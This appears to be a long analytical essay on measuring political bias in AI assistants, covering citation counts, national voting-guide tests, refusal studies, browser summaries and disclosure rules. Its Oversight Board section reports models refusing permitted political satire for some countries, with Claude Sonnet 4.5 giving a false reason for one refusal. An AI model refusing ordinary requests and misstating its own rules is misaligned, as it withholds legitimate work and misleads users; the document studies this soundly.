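Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20, although NewsGuard had chosen equal numbers of sites from each side. The gap could reflect how often the sites published rather than a left slant in the chatbots, because the progressive networks had published much more often in the period NewsGuard examined. A search system that picked recent, relevant pages would have cited them more, regardless of their politics.

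A source-lean score would have been little help. The Alaska Independent's web address was registered on 30 May 2026, so by the autumn the site had only a short record to rate, and it had none in a collection of links that Twitter users had shared years before. A count like Yang's would list it as an outlet of unknown leaning or leave it out of the news category. Audience scores therefore tend to miss the sites most likely to mislead readers about their politics.

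### Whether the mainstream is a partisan baseline

Conservative critics worry more about chatbots' use of real national newspapers than about their use of fake local ones. According to Fox News, these critics argue that chatbots rely on and promote left-leaning media while silencing opposing views. The Media Research Center has run studies to support this argument.

On this view, treating some outlets as mainstream is already a political choice. If New York Times writers, the people who rate news sites and the people who train AI models mostly share the same assumptions, each group will find the others' work neutral. The audience scores add to the problem because they place the New York Times in the centre. An assistant can then draw almost entirely on outlets that many Republicans distrust, and a researcher will still report that 85% of its sources are moderate.

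The usual reply is that the assistants are selecting for accuracy. If more right-leaning than left-leaning outlets fail a reliability test, an assistant that applies the same test to every outlet will cite fewer right-leaning ones. Some evidence supports such a difference, at least on particular subjects. In McAllister and colleagues' count, the three newspapers with the least accurate climate coverage were all conservative.

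A made-up example shows how much of the imbalance this reply can explain. If there were 100 outlets on each side, and 90 on the left but only 30 on the right passed the reliability test, a neutral filter would leave three left-leaning outlets for every right-leaning one. That is a large imbalance without any political preference, but it is far below OpenAI's 48 to 1. For reliability alone to produce that ratio, only about two of the right-leaning outlets could pass.

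Critics are right that right-leaning outlets receive a very small share of citations. Licences, blocking, search rankings and reliability probably all contribute to this. The scoring method also contributes, because it puts a reliable conservative newspaper such as The Wall Street Journal in the centre and leaves the right-leaning category mostly to outlets with a narrower and more partisan readership. The small share therefore doesn't establish that anyone set out to exclude conservatives.

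They also have a point about the ratings. The scores Yang used agree closely across several rating organisations, which shows that the raters apply similar standards, but not that a conservative would accept those standards. A rating is more convincing when it depends on things both sides can check, such as whether an outlet corrects its errors, than when the rater has to judge whether a headline is misleading.

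An outlet can also be worth citing because it argues a position well. A government statistical agency is a better source than either side's magazines for how many people earn the minimum wage. But an assistant explaining why conservatives oppose an increase should draw on conservatives who argue the case well, and a filter that treats opinionated outlets as poor sources may remove them. Reuters can report in a sentence that Ryan Bourne wants local policymakers to set the wage, but it won't usually give his reasons at length. An assistant that gets both its facts and its account of the arguments from the same few agencies could be very accurate and still not explain one side's position the way its supporters would.

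### What links don't show about an answer

A link counts the same whether the assistant relies on the source, disagrees with it or only takes a date from it. Petersen and colleagues' count of climate contrarians' names had the same weakness. An assistant that cites a right-leaning site to rebut it would look more balanced in a source count, although a conservative reader might be less satisfied with the answer.

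An answer can also lean the opposite way politically from its sources, as happened with Truth Search, and good sources didn't ensure accuracy in NewsBench. Readers may not make these distinctions. Yang mentions an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations made people trust an AI answer more, even when the citations were invalid or irrelevant.

News is also a small part of what assistants cite. In Yang's data, 91% of the links went to other kinds of page, including about 10% to social media. An answer about the minimum wage might cite Senator Murphy's website, the Economic Policy Institute and the Cato Institute. All three have clear positions on the subject, but a count of news outlets might omit them all. An answer that comes entirely from training has no links to count.

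Assistants that cite the same sources can still frame an issue differently. Two assistants could both cite only Choi and Beggin's article on the $25 bill, but one could open with the few workers who earn $7.25 and the other with the many who earn less than $25. A source count would still record one link to the same newspaper for each.

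## Tests that change the country, the language or the wording

An American scale can misplace a British newspaper, and Anthropic's paired prompts have a similar weakness outside the United States. Sweden has eight parties in parliament, so a tester writing a pair of opposing requests would have to leave out most of the parties.

Voting guides offer a ready-made alternative in northern Europe. These online questionnaires ask people about a few dozen policies and show which party agrees with them most. The guides record every party's position on every question, so a tester who uses one doesn't have to decide which views count as the opposite ends of the debate. Testers in Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have used them, though each had a different idea of what a neutral assistant would do.

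### Eight parties and 107 proposals in Sweden

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models in Swedish in the weeks before the election of 13 September. They took 97 proposals from three popular voting guides, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. One version of each combination called the proposal a good idea, one called it a bad idea and one was meant to be neutral. The models wrote about 148,000 texts in all.

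Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour (+2) to wholly against (−2). Bruinsma and colleagues put the parties' answers in the voting guides on the same scale, then calculated the average distance between each model's neutral-prompt texts and each party.

The Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, were the closest party to all six models, but the gaps were small. Claude's average distance was 1.48 from the Social Democrats and 1.60 from the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, and Grok was almost equally close to both. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In its press release, Chalmers University of Technology quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

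The scoring is a reason to doubt even that. A party's answer could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, but never 0, while a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts on every issue would score 0 throughout. The party closest to that model would be the one that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". This matters most for OpenAI's model, which usually wrote balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

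The neutral prompts were also not very neutral. The paper's example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already specifies a side. With the neutral prompts, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are on opposite sides politically. These models also leaned towards banning burqas in public and imprisoning children. They were probably mostly following the wording of the prompts.

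It is safer to compare the models with one another, since they all received the same prompts. Grok averaged +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero. Grok also opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). A habit of agreeing with the prompt can't explain why it took the conservative side on both gender proposals. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links this to Elon Musk's stated wish for Grok to be closer to his own politics.

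On the third legal gender, however, Grok's answer matched the position of most of the Swedish parliament. The Social Democrats, the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats completely disagreed with the proposal, and the Liberals disagreed more mildly. The other models supported it, as did only three smaller parties, the Left, Green and Centre parties. An American reader might still see Grok's answer as slanted and the other models' answers as ordinary.

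Even an average can mislead here, because texts from the same model varied widely. Grok's 77 texts on the subject included 20 wholly against the proposal, 11 wholly in favour and 25 balanced or unclear, so the kind of text a user asked for probably made a large difference. The labels also need a human check. Bruinsma and colleagues had planned one for 540 texts but hadn't finished it when the paper appeared.

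### Party recommendations in Denmark and the Netherlands

The Danish study, which the University of Copenhagen describes in *Researchers*, had two parts. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues asked models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which are voting guides that individual candidates fill in. The researchers placed the answers on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. All the models were at or left of the centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

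In the second part, the researchers asked chatbots to recommend a party to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates and the economically liberal Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first. Venstre is a centre-right party and one of the country's oldest and largest.

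The results of the two parts don't match very well. The favoured parties were spread across the whole range, but the Social Democrats should have gained most if the models had simply steered voters towards their own position. Testing a model's own opinions therefore seems a poor way to predict which party it will recommend.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *AP warns* (2025) that chatbots gave an even narrower range of recommendations before the election of October 2025. The regulator gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with two established voting guides (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in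 over 80% for one chatbot. The PVV accounted for about 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA for about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

With 15 parties and an equal number of profiles for each, two parties should have come first in about 13% of cases. Even if large parties are a sensible guess for any voter, 56% is too high, because polls gave the two parties only just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly. They also seldom put the centrist D66 first, which narrowly won the election.

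Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. He thinks a language model picks a party that fits the general direction of the user's views and seems like a safe choice, and has trouble telling similar parties apart. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often. JA21 is a fairly new right-wing party with much less media coverage than its larger rivals.

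### What each country's test took as the centre

All three tests found some unevenness, but their results aren't three measurements of the same thing.

| Test | What the models did | What a neutral model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Wrote texts about policy proposals | Be no closer to one party than to another |
| Denmark, first part | Took positions on political statements | Land in the middle of two axes |
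| Denmark, second part | Recommended parties to fictitious voters | Spread its recommendations in line with the voters' views |
| Netherlands | Recommended parties to fictitious voters | Give the same matches as the voting guides |

The Dutch standard is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require a political middle. If someone holds the CDA's views, the CDA is a good answer, wherever it stands between left and right. An assistant would be neutral by this standard however often it recommended radical parties, provided that it recommended them to voters with radical views.

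The other two standards need a political centre, which is hard to find when there are several parties and more than one axis. Sweden's Social Democrats are somewhat to the left on the economy but have moved right on crime and defence. A model that agreed with them on everything would look left-wing in a test with many questions about taxes and right-wing in one with many questions about prisons. On the third legal gender, no party was near the middle for a model to agree with.

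Using a voting guide as the baseline is also a choice. The Swedish distances gave equal weight to all eight parties, regardless of size, and to every issue. A guide includes only positions that parties hold. W. Lance Bennett thought newspapers chose their opinions in roughly the same way, except that a guide uses parties' stated positions rather than how loudly their leaders are arguing. National guides also don't cover local elections. The NL Times reported in March 2026 that the Dutch regulator was warning voters again, this time because chatbots ignored local parties ahead of municipal elections.

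Before Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers built Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that took its range of positions directly from the party manifestos. They instructed it to attribute claims to the party that made them, not present them as fact, and to say when a manifesto didn't cover a subject. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the result was less biased but that a determined user could still push it in one direction. The design at least shows where the positions come from, and nobody has to decide which party is in the middle.

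### Satire of a king in Thailand and a king in Britain

Another way to test a national baseline is to change only the country a request concerns. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) does this with criticism of leaders and governments. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the ten models it tested was Meta's.

In March 2026 the Board asked the models for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Only two of the ten are Western by the usual definition, so this isn't a comparison of the West with everyone else.

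On average the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
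| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made both the third and sixth models, so a company's home country or general policy can't explain the pattern by itself. DeepSeek is Chinese, but its models weren't unusual.

Some refusals included false reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked five times for a flyer against each leader. It wrote one every time for Donald Trump and King Charles. It refused every time for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand, and four times for President Erdogan of Turkey. In one of the Erdogan refusals, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." A user who had asked only about Turkey would have had no reason to doubt that claim.

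When the Board asked whether users should support a government, the models that answered were more likely to say yes for the permissive places, so the results don't show that the models approve of authoritarian governments. Llama always advised against supporting the restrictive governments and nearly always mentioned human rights in its reasoning. But the models were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against those governments, often because of the danger to the protester. Llama could therefore condemn the Chinese Communist Party when asked for an opinion and still refuse to write a flyer against Xi.

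The concern about danger complicates the Board's conclusion that the models were extending repressive laws to users abroad. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but the flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so it could reasonably be read as coming from someone there. Handing out a flyer against the king is far more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and the models refused limericks less often than flyers overall. Refusals that cite a country's law are better evidence for the Board's conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't produce content that violated Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although nothing in the request showed that those laws applied to the user.

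Taiwan doesn't fit the Board's explanation. It has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board's table of Taiwan results conflicts with its text for several other models, but not for this one. The model may treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive because China claims the island as its territory. If so, the sovereignty dispute affected requests unrelated to it, such as one for a joke about the president. The Board didn't test this, and it can't say whether the cause was training text, safety training or a deliberate restriction.

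### A default that fits the user and one from elsewhere

A refusal that mentions Thai law could be useful to a user in Bangkok, who may need the warning, but it holds a user in Copenhagen to a law that doesn't bind them. Similarly, an answer about the minimum wage that discusses Democrats and Republicans suits someone in Ohio, but a Dane who asked in general terms would get an account of another country's debate.

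Language is one clue an assistant has to where its user lives. The Board used only English, so its results don't show what would happen in Thai or Arabic. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) compared how favourably models describe world leaders in different languages. Their responses generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but were more positive about authoritarian figures when the prompts were in Mandarin.

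There are at least two possible explanations: the model may draw more on Mandarin text, much of which comes from a country that censors criticism of its leaders, or it may infer that the user is Chinese and adjust to what a Chinese user would expect. The second would resemble a finding from the 2024 American election. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that models changed their answers when users said they were Democrats or Hispanic. Either way, this would be a poor local default, because people in Taiwan and Singapore also speak Mandarin and live under very different governments.

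The European results are also ambiguous. In an American test similar to the Swedish one, all the models leaned towards the Democrats and away from the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the models looked more central in Sweden partly because Swedish politics is further to the left on issues such as tax and welfare. If that is right, the models may not have adapted to Sweden at all, and their imported default may just happen to be closer to the Swedish centre. The same text in favour of public health care, for example, could count as left-wing in Ohio and ordinary in Stockholm.

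Brandl points out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language, typically American sources, so nobody knows how much they have learned about Danish politics. A chatbot that fails to recommend Venstre might have learned too little about the party, or it might have learned the party's programme and still favour another. The recommendations look the same in both cases, but training on more Danish text would help only in the first.

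A tester could separate the effects of language and country by asking about the Danish minimum wage in Danish and English, then about the American one in both languages. If the answers changed only with the country in the question, the assistant would be using local knowledge whatever language the user wrote in. If they changed with the language, it would be guessing about the user or relying on different text. The Swedish and American tests can't show this because they differed in language, parties and issues. A tester would also need to control for the user's location and the web search, since an assistant that understands a country well can still search badly. Gemini never cited Iceland's public broadcaster when it answered Icelandic questions from the web.

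### Names for people, armed groups and places

Even within one language, an assistant has to choose between words that different sides prefer. The Associated Press tells its reporters to avoid both "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented", and to describe a person's situation instead. By that standard, the Swedish item about reporting "undocumented migrants" isn't neutral, at least in its English translation. The BBC doesn't call Hamas a terrorist organisation in its own voice, but reports that the British government and others do. Many people in Britain think the BBC is failing to state a plain fact.

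Place names show how a default can depend on location. After President Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, Google Maps began to show "Gulf of America" to users in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to users in Mexico and both names to everyone else. This avoids arguments with each government, but people in the two countries each see their own country's name as the normal one. A map can easily show a second name in brackets, but an assistant's answers would soon become hard to read if it did this for every contested term.

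If a user asks about "illegals", the assistant can repeat the word, silently replace it or explain the disagreement over it. Repeating users' terms makes conversation easier but suggests to each user that their side's term is the neutral one. Replacing a term can feel like a correction, and a conservative may reasonably think an assistant is biased if it replaces "illegals" but keeps "undocumented".

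The Swedish test gives some indirect evidence about how far models follow a user. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, between 83% and 93% of the texts supported it, depending on the model. When the prompt called it a bad idea, between 97% and 99% opposed it. The models usually argued for the side the prompt took, as someone who asks for a persuasive speech would want. These figures don't show whether the models also adopt the user's vocabulary, because a model can argue for deportation without writing "illegals".

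A better test would change one term in the question, keep the rest the same and count which term the assistant uses in its answer. The count would need to separate terms the assistant adopts from those it only attributes to others, as in "what critics call illegals".

### What AI browsers do to partisan articles

When Chrome, Edge or Perplexity's Comet summarises the news article a user has open, it can keep the journalist's wording or replace it. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected summaries from all three browsers for 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. They then used GPT-5.2 to rate the slant of every article and summary.

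The browsers' summaries were more neutral than the original for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning articles. About 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries, so the browsers rarely added a slant. The paper's title emphasises the reduction in slant, but roughly seven in ten slanted articles got summaries that were no more neutral than the original.

Some of the reduction could come from mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, which matched human ratings of slant 80% of the time in a check of 25 articles and their summaries. If it wrongly rated a neutral article as slanted but rated the summary correctly, the browser would appear to have removed a slant that was never there. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction, because the judge seldom found a slant in the summaries of neutral articles.

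Chrome and Comet treated left-leaning and right-leaning articles about equally, but Edge made 53% of the right-leaning articles more neutral and 34% of the left-leaning ones. Comet did this to 19% of the right-leaning articles, so a reader of a conservative site would more often get a milder version in Edge than in Comet.

All three browsers also softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. On average, 41% of pro-Republican articles got more neutral summaries, compared with 23% of anti-Republican ones. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. The sample had about five articles critical of Republicans for each favourable one. Someone who relied on the summaries would see less partisan writing overall, but that ratio would rise to between six and seven to one, leaving aside the few neutral articles that gained a stance.

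Xia and colleagues examined examples and suggest that the articles may simply express praise and criticism differently, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the browsers are biased against Republicans. Suppose one article praises a politician with adjectives and another criticises one by reporting a court case. A summary that keeps only the facts would drop the adjectives but include the court case, so the same rule would affect the two parties unequally.

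The summaries were fairly accurate. On average, the article fully supported 83% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5% and didn't fully confirm the rest. Accuracy hardly varied between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The browsers also toned down anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and made 78% of the most engaging articles duller.

This may be an improvement for someone who avoids the news because it is so angry, but anger can also be informative. If a local reporter is furious about unsafe housing, readers can tell from the tone how serious the reporter thinks the problem is. A summary that lists "concerns about housing conditions" leaves that out. Xia and colleagues also mention the argument that loaded language makes a journalist's bias easier to see.

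I think this is the more serious loss. A column against the $25 minimum wage might call it a job-killing fantasy, cite the Employment Policies Institute's survey and never mention that any economist disagrees. If a browser removed "job-killing fantasy" and kept the survey, its summary would score better for neutrality but contain the same one-sided evidence, now written like a wire report. Readers of the column would at least have known they were reading an argument. To balance the evidence, the browser would have to add some from outside the article, and the result would no longer be a summary of what the columnist wrote.

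## Whether users should be told about the defaults

A browser summary that removes a columnist's anger but keeps the one-sided evidence would do less harm if readers knew the anger had been removed. The same is true of many defaults in other assistants, because users can't allow for a choice they don't know about. But some ways of telling them would help much more than others.

### Four things a company could disclose

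A company can publish its general rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or its system prompt. It can show who owns and funds each source an answer cites. It can also have the assistant add a note to the answer explaining how it chose the range of views, which the big assistants don't normally do.

Suppose a voter asked about Alaska's Senate race in the autumn of 2026 and got an answer that cited the Alaska Independent. She might have learned from the company's rules that it prefers reliable sources, and from the system prompt that the model was told to search the web, but she wouldn't have learned from either that a progressive publisher runs the site. A few words beside the link would have been enough to disclose this. A note on the range of views might have explained why the answer left out some candidates, but not who runs the site.

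Users mostly learn about rules and prompts from other people. Few voters will read the Model Spec, but reporters read Grok's prompt in July 2025 and told the public what xAI had changed. Publishing these documents also takes little work. Telling users who owns each site takes more, because someone has to research thousands of sites and keep up with new ones. A note in the answer takes the reader some time on every question.

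### A sample note on the minimum wage

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage, and the assistant ends its answer with this note:

> This answer covers the bills in Congress, which would set the federal minimum wage at $15 to $25 an hour, and the case for keeping it at $7.25. Its evidence on jobs comes from surveys of American economists. It doesn't cover leaving the wage to states and cities, or countries where unions negotiate pay. The assistant searched for "federal minimum wage increase" and opened six pages.

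This disclosure would tell readers that the range comes from bills in Congress, so it will change when those bills do. A Dane would see that the answer is about an American debate. Someone who had never heard the case for letting local policymakers set the wage could ask for it.

But the note leaves out the most important choice in the answer, which is what surveys to rely on. "Surveys of American economists" could mean the divided Chicago panel or the Employment Policies Institute's survey, in which most respondents opposed $15. Naming the survey would help only readers who knew something about its sponsor. The note also doesn't cover the answer's wording, so readers wouldn't learn whether the assistant had considered and rejected the phrase "living wage".

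The list of omissions is also selective. It could have included abolishing the federal minimum or topping up low pay through the tax system. A model can list only the omissions it identifies, and those are probably not the ones that matter most. Mentioning two might even persuade readers that there are no others.

The note might also be inaccurate. A company could take the search terms and the pages opened straight from its logs, but the model itself would have to write the explanation of the range. Models sometimes give false accounts of their own rules, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it refused the Oversight Board's request for a flyer against President Erdogan.

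Even an accurate note about the defaults might not undo the impression an answer leaves. Koehler's participants knew how he had picked the two opposing comments, and the comments still distorted their judgement. A note would therefore probably be most useful to readers who respond by asking another question.

### What American and European rules require

The US government accepts disclosure as a partial alternative to neutrality in the models it buys. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may still deliberately build in a partisan judgement if the user asked for it or can readily see it. They can disclose such judgements through the model's system prompt, specifications or test results.

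The White House budget office issued the guidance for buyers on 11 December 2025. Agencies must get at least four things from a seller: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, help for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the order's principles. They can also ask for more, including system prompts and bias test results. The guidance binds agencies and, through contracts, the companies that sell to them. The documents are read mainly by procurement officers, and a person using ChatGPT at home sees them only if OpenAI also publishes them.

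In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that a company could break the existing law against deceiving customers by distorting an assistant's answers to serve an ideological aim it hadn't disclosed. According to the opening of the draft, which appears in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avoid deception by being truthful about the model's aims. It would have to make clear that it was putting other objectives ahead of the ones users had asked for or would expect.

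The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reads the draft as requiring companies to disclose such aims repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that a company couldn't bury the disclosure in its terms of service. By that standard, publishing Grok's prompt on GitHub in July 2025 would probably not have been enough to disclose xAI's instruction about media bias.

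However, the proposal would not cover most of what an assistant treats as neutral. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC is concerned with intentional steering and treats errors caused by the technology's limits differently. Nobody at an AI company decided that the minimum wage debate should have two sides, so there may be no hidden aim to disclose, even though users who hear only two sides get the same answer whether or not anyone intended it.

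The objections to the proposal are mostly about who would decide what counts as a distortion. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government must not make itself the arbiter of truth. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, warns that an undisclosed departure from the government's version of the truth would become "presumptively deceptive". According to TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, the draft refers to companies' "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality", so a company could be at risk even if it never promised to be neutral.

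These critics have a good point about questions of value. The FTC can check whether a company lied about its model's instructions, but not whether $15 is the right minimum wage. Even on the employment effects, it would have to decide which economists to believe before calling an answer distorted. The proposal also singles out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems as a reason companies might distort their answers, so the FTC is not neutral in this argument. The FTC took comments until 31 July and doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

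European Union law focuses more on whether people know they are dealing with AI than on whether they know its defaults. Under the AI Act, companies must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious, as it usually is to ChatGPT users. Makers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content, including the websites that supplied the most text. That summary could help settle claims such as Brookings's that Reddit and Wikipedia supply the largest share, but it would be much less help in explaining why a particular answer quoted the Cato Institute.

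Two other European laws require related disclosures. The Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google's, to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and to publish a version of the assessment. The European Media Freedom Act requires news outlets to disclose their owners and the state advertising money they receive. An assistant could include this information in its answers, but the law requires only the outlet to disclose it. None of these laws requires an assistant to be politically balanced or to explain how it chose its range of views.

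### Two kinds of nutrition label

The British think tank IPPR wants assistants to explain more in the answer itself. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* says AI companies make "invisible editorial choices", and the think tank has proposed standard "nutrition labels" for AI-generated news. The labels would show what kinds of material an answer draws on, such as peer-reviewed studies or articles by professional journalists.

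A label that listed only the types of source would miss the problem IPPR itself found, which was ChatGPT's heavy use of The Guardian. An answer based on The Guardian and one based on The Telegraph would both get the label "professional journalism". To show the pattern, the label would have to cover many answers, like the annual figures a broadcaster might publish. This would be more useful to regulators and researchers than to someone reading a single answer.

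NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites, already sells labels for individual sources. In May 2026 it upgraded its browser extension to show its ratings beside every source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. Each site gets a score from 0 to 100, and a longer "Nutrition Label" describes its ownership, financing and editorial practices. The extension could have warned a voter about the Alaska Independent if NewsGuard had already rated the site.

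Hardly anyone sees these ratings. The extension costs $4.95 a month, according to Novaknown, and its Chrome Web Store page lists 20,000 users. Even if only 200 million people used ChatGPT and Gemini, that would be one in 10,000 of them. The users most likely to pay probably already check their sources.

| Rule, proposal or product | Who has to act | What they disclose | Whether ordinary users see it |
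|---|---|---|---|
| US order and buying guidance | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Documents about the model, sometimes with prompts and bias tests | Only if the company also publishes them |
| FTC proposal | Companies that deliberately steer answers | The aim of the steering | Yes, if it takes effect and a company discloses the steering instead of stopping it |
| EU AI Act | Makers of AI systems and models | That the user is dealing with AI, and a summary of training content | The notice, yes; the summary, only if they look for it |
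| European Media Freedom Act | News outlets | Owners and state advertising | On the outlet's own site |
| IPPR's labels | Nobody yet | The kinds of source behind an answer | Yes, if a government adopts them |
| NewsGuard's extension | Nobody | A score and details of the publisher | Only subscribers |

### What links and labels do to readers

The most common disclosure in an AI answer is a link to a source, and people seem to respond to links without checking them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime and whether immigration takes jobs from US citizens. Some participants saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. They rated the answers on a seven-point scale for accuracy, bias and three similar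 qualities.

Links raised average trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. When Li and Aral replaced one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by only 0.02, too little to distinguish from no change. Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

Links increased trust only slightly, and the effect varied by subject. It was significant for answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes or healthcare. People may already have firm views on those four subjects, so a few links make little difference. The experiment is good evidence that readers don't check links, but its evidence that links increase trust is weaker for the most partisan subjects.

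Another experiment found that readers sometimes do notice bad citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. They also trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The result may differ from Li and Aral's because they spoiled only one link in each answer, which is easier to miss than a citation unrelated to the subject. A partisan lookalike site would be even harder to spot, because its pages are about the right subject.

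Li and Aral also tested something close to publishing a company's general rules. One group read a short explanation of how Google's AI search works, including its advantages and limitations, such as bias. The explanation had no effect on average trust (−0.01). Highlighting claims for which Google had found conflicting evidence or no evidence lowered trust by 0.16, even when the highlighting also marked well-supported claims in green. People evidently respond more to marks on particular claims than to a general account of the system.

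The best evidence on labels for news sites is a field experiment by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022). It used NewsGuard's extension, which put a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. According to Nieman Lab, more than 3,300 people answered surveys between May and July 2020, and about 970 of them also let the researchers monitor their online news reading.

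Aslett and colleagues asked a randomly chosen part of the sample to install the extension. They detected no average change in how much people read low-quality news sites, and could rule out even small effects on belief in popular falsehoods about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. They found some evidence that the heaviest readers of unreliable sites moved to better ones. Most people already read few such sites, so a label could do little to change their reading.

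Chatbot users might respond to labels differently from search users. A person who sees a red shield in search results can pick another link, but an assistant has already used the source by the time its user sees the label. The user would have to discount part of the answer without knowing which sentences came from the flagged page. Labels would probably work better if the assistant took account of them, but then the company would again be choosing the sources.

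### What a warning about slant does

In two experiments, researchers warned people about AI bias before a political conversation with an AI, then measured how far it changed their minds. For *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) recruited 3,208 Americans and told a language model to shift their views on housing or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short warning that these models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively.

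Without a warning, attitudes moved an average of about 8 points out of 100 in the direction the model argued. The warning cut this movement by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant.

In their second study, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the model would argue. This group's attitudes moved 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning. With around 400 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from naming the side, but its results don't support the idea that users need to know the direction of a slant before they can resist it.

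DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a drawback to such warnings, which made ChatGPT less persuasive. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to talk them out of it while staying truthful. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Another group read a stronger version, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

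| | No warning | Lighter warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Loss of persuasion | – | 23% | 28% |

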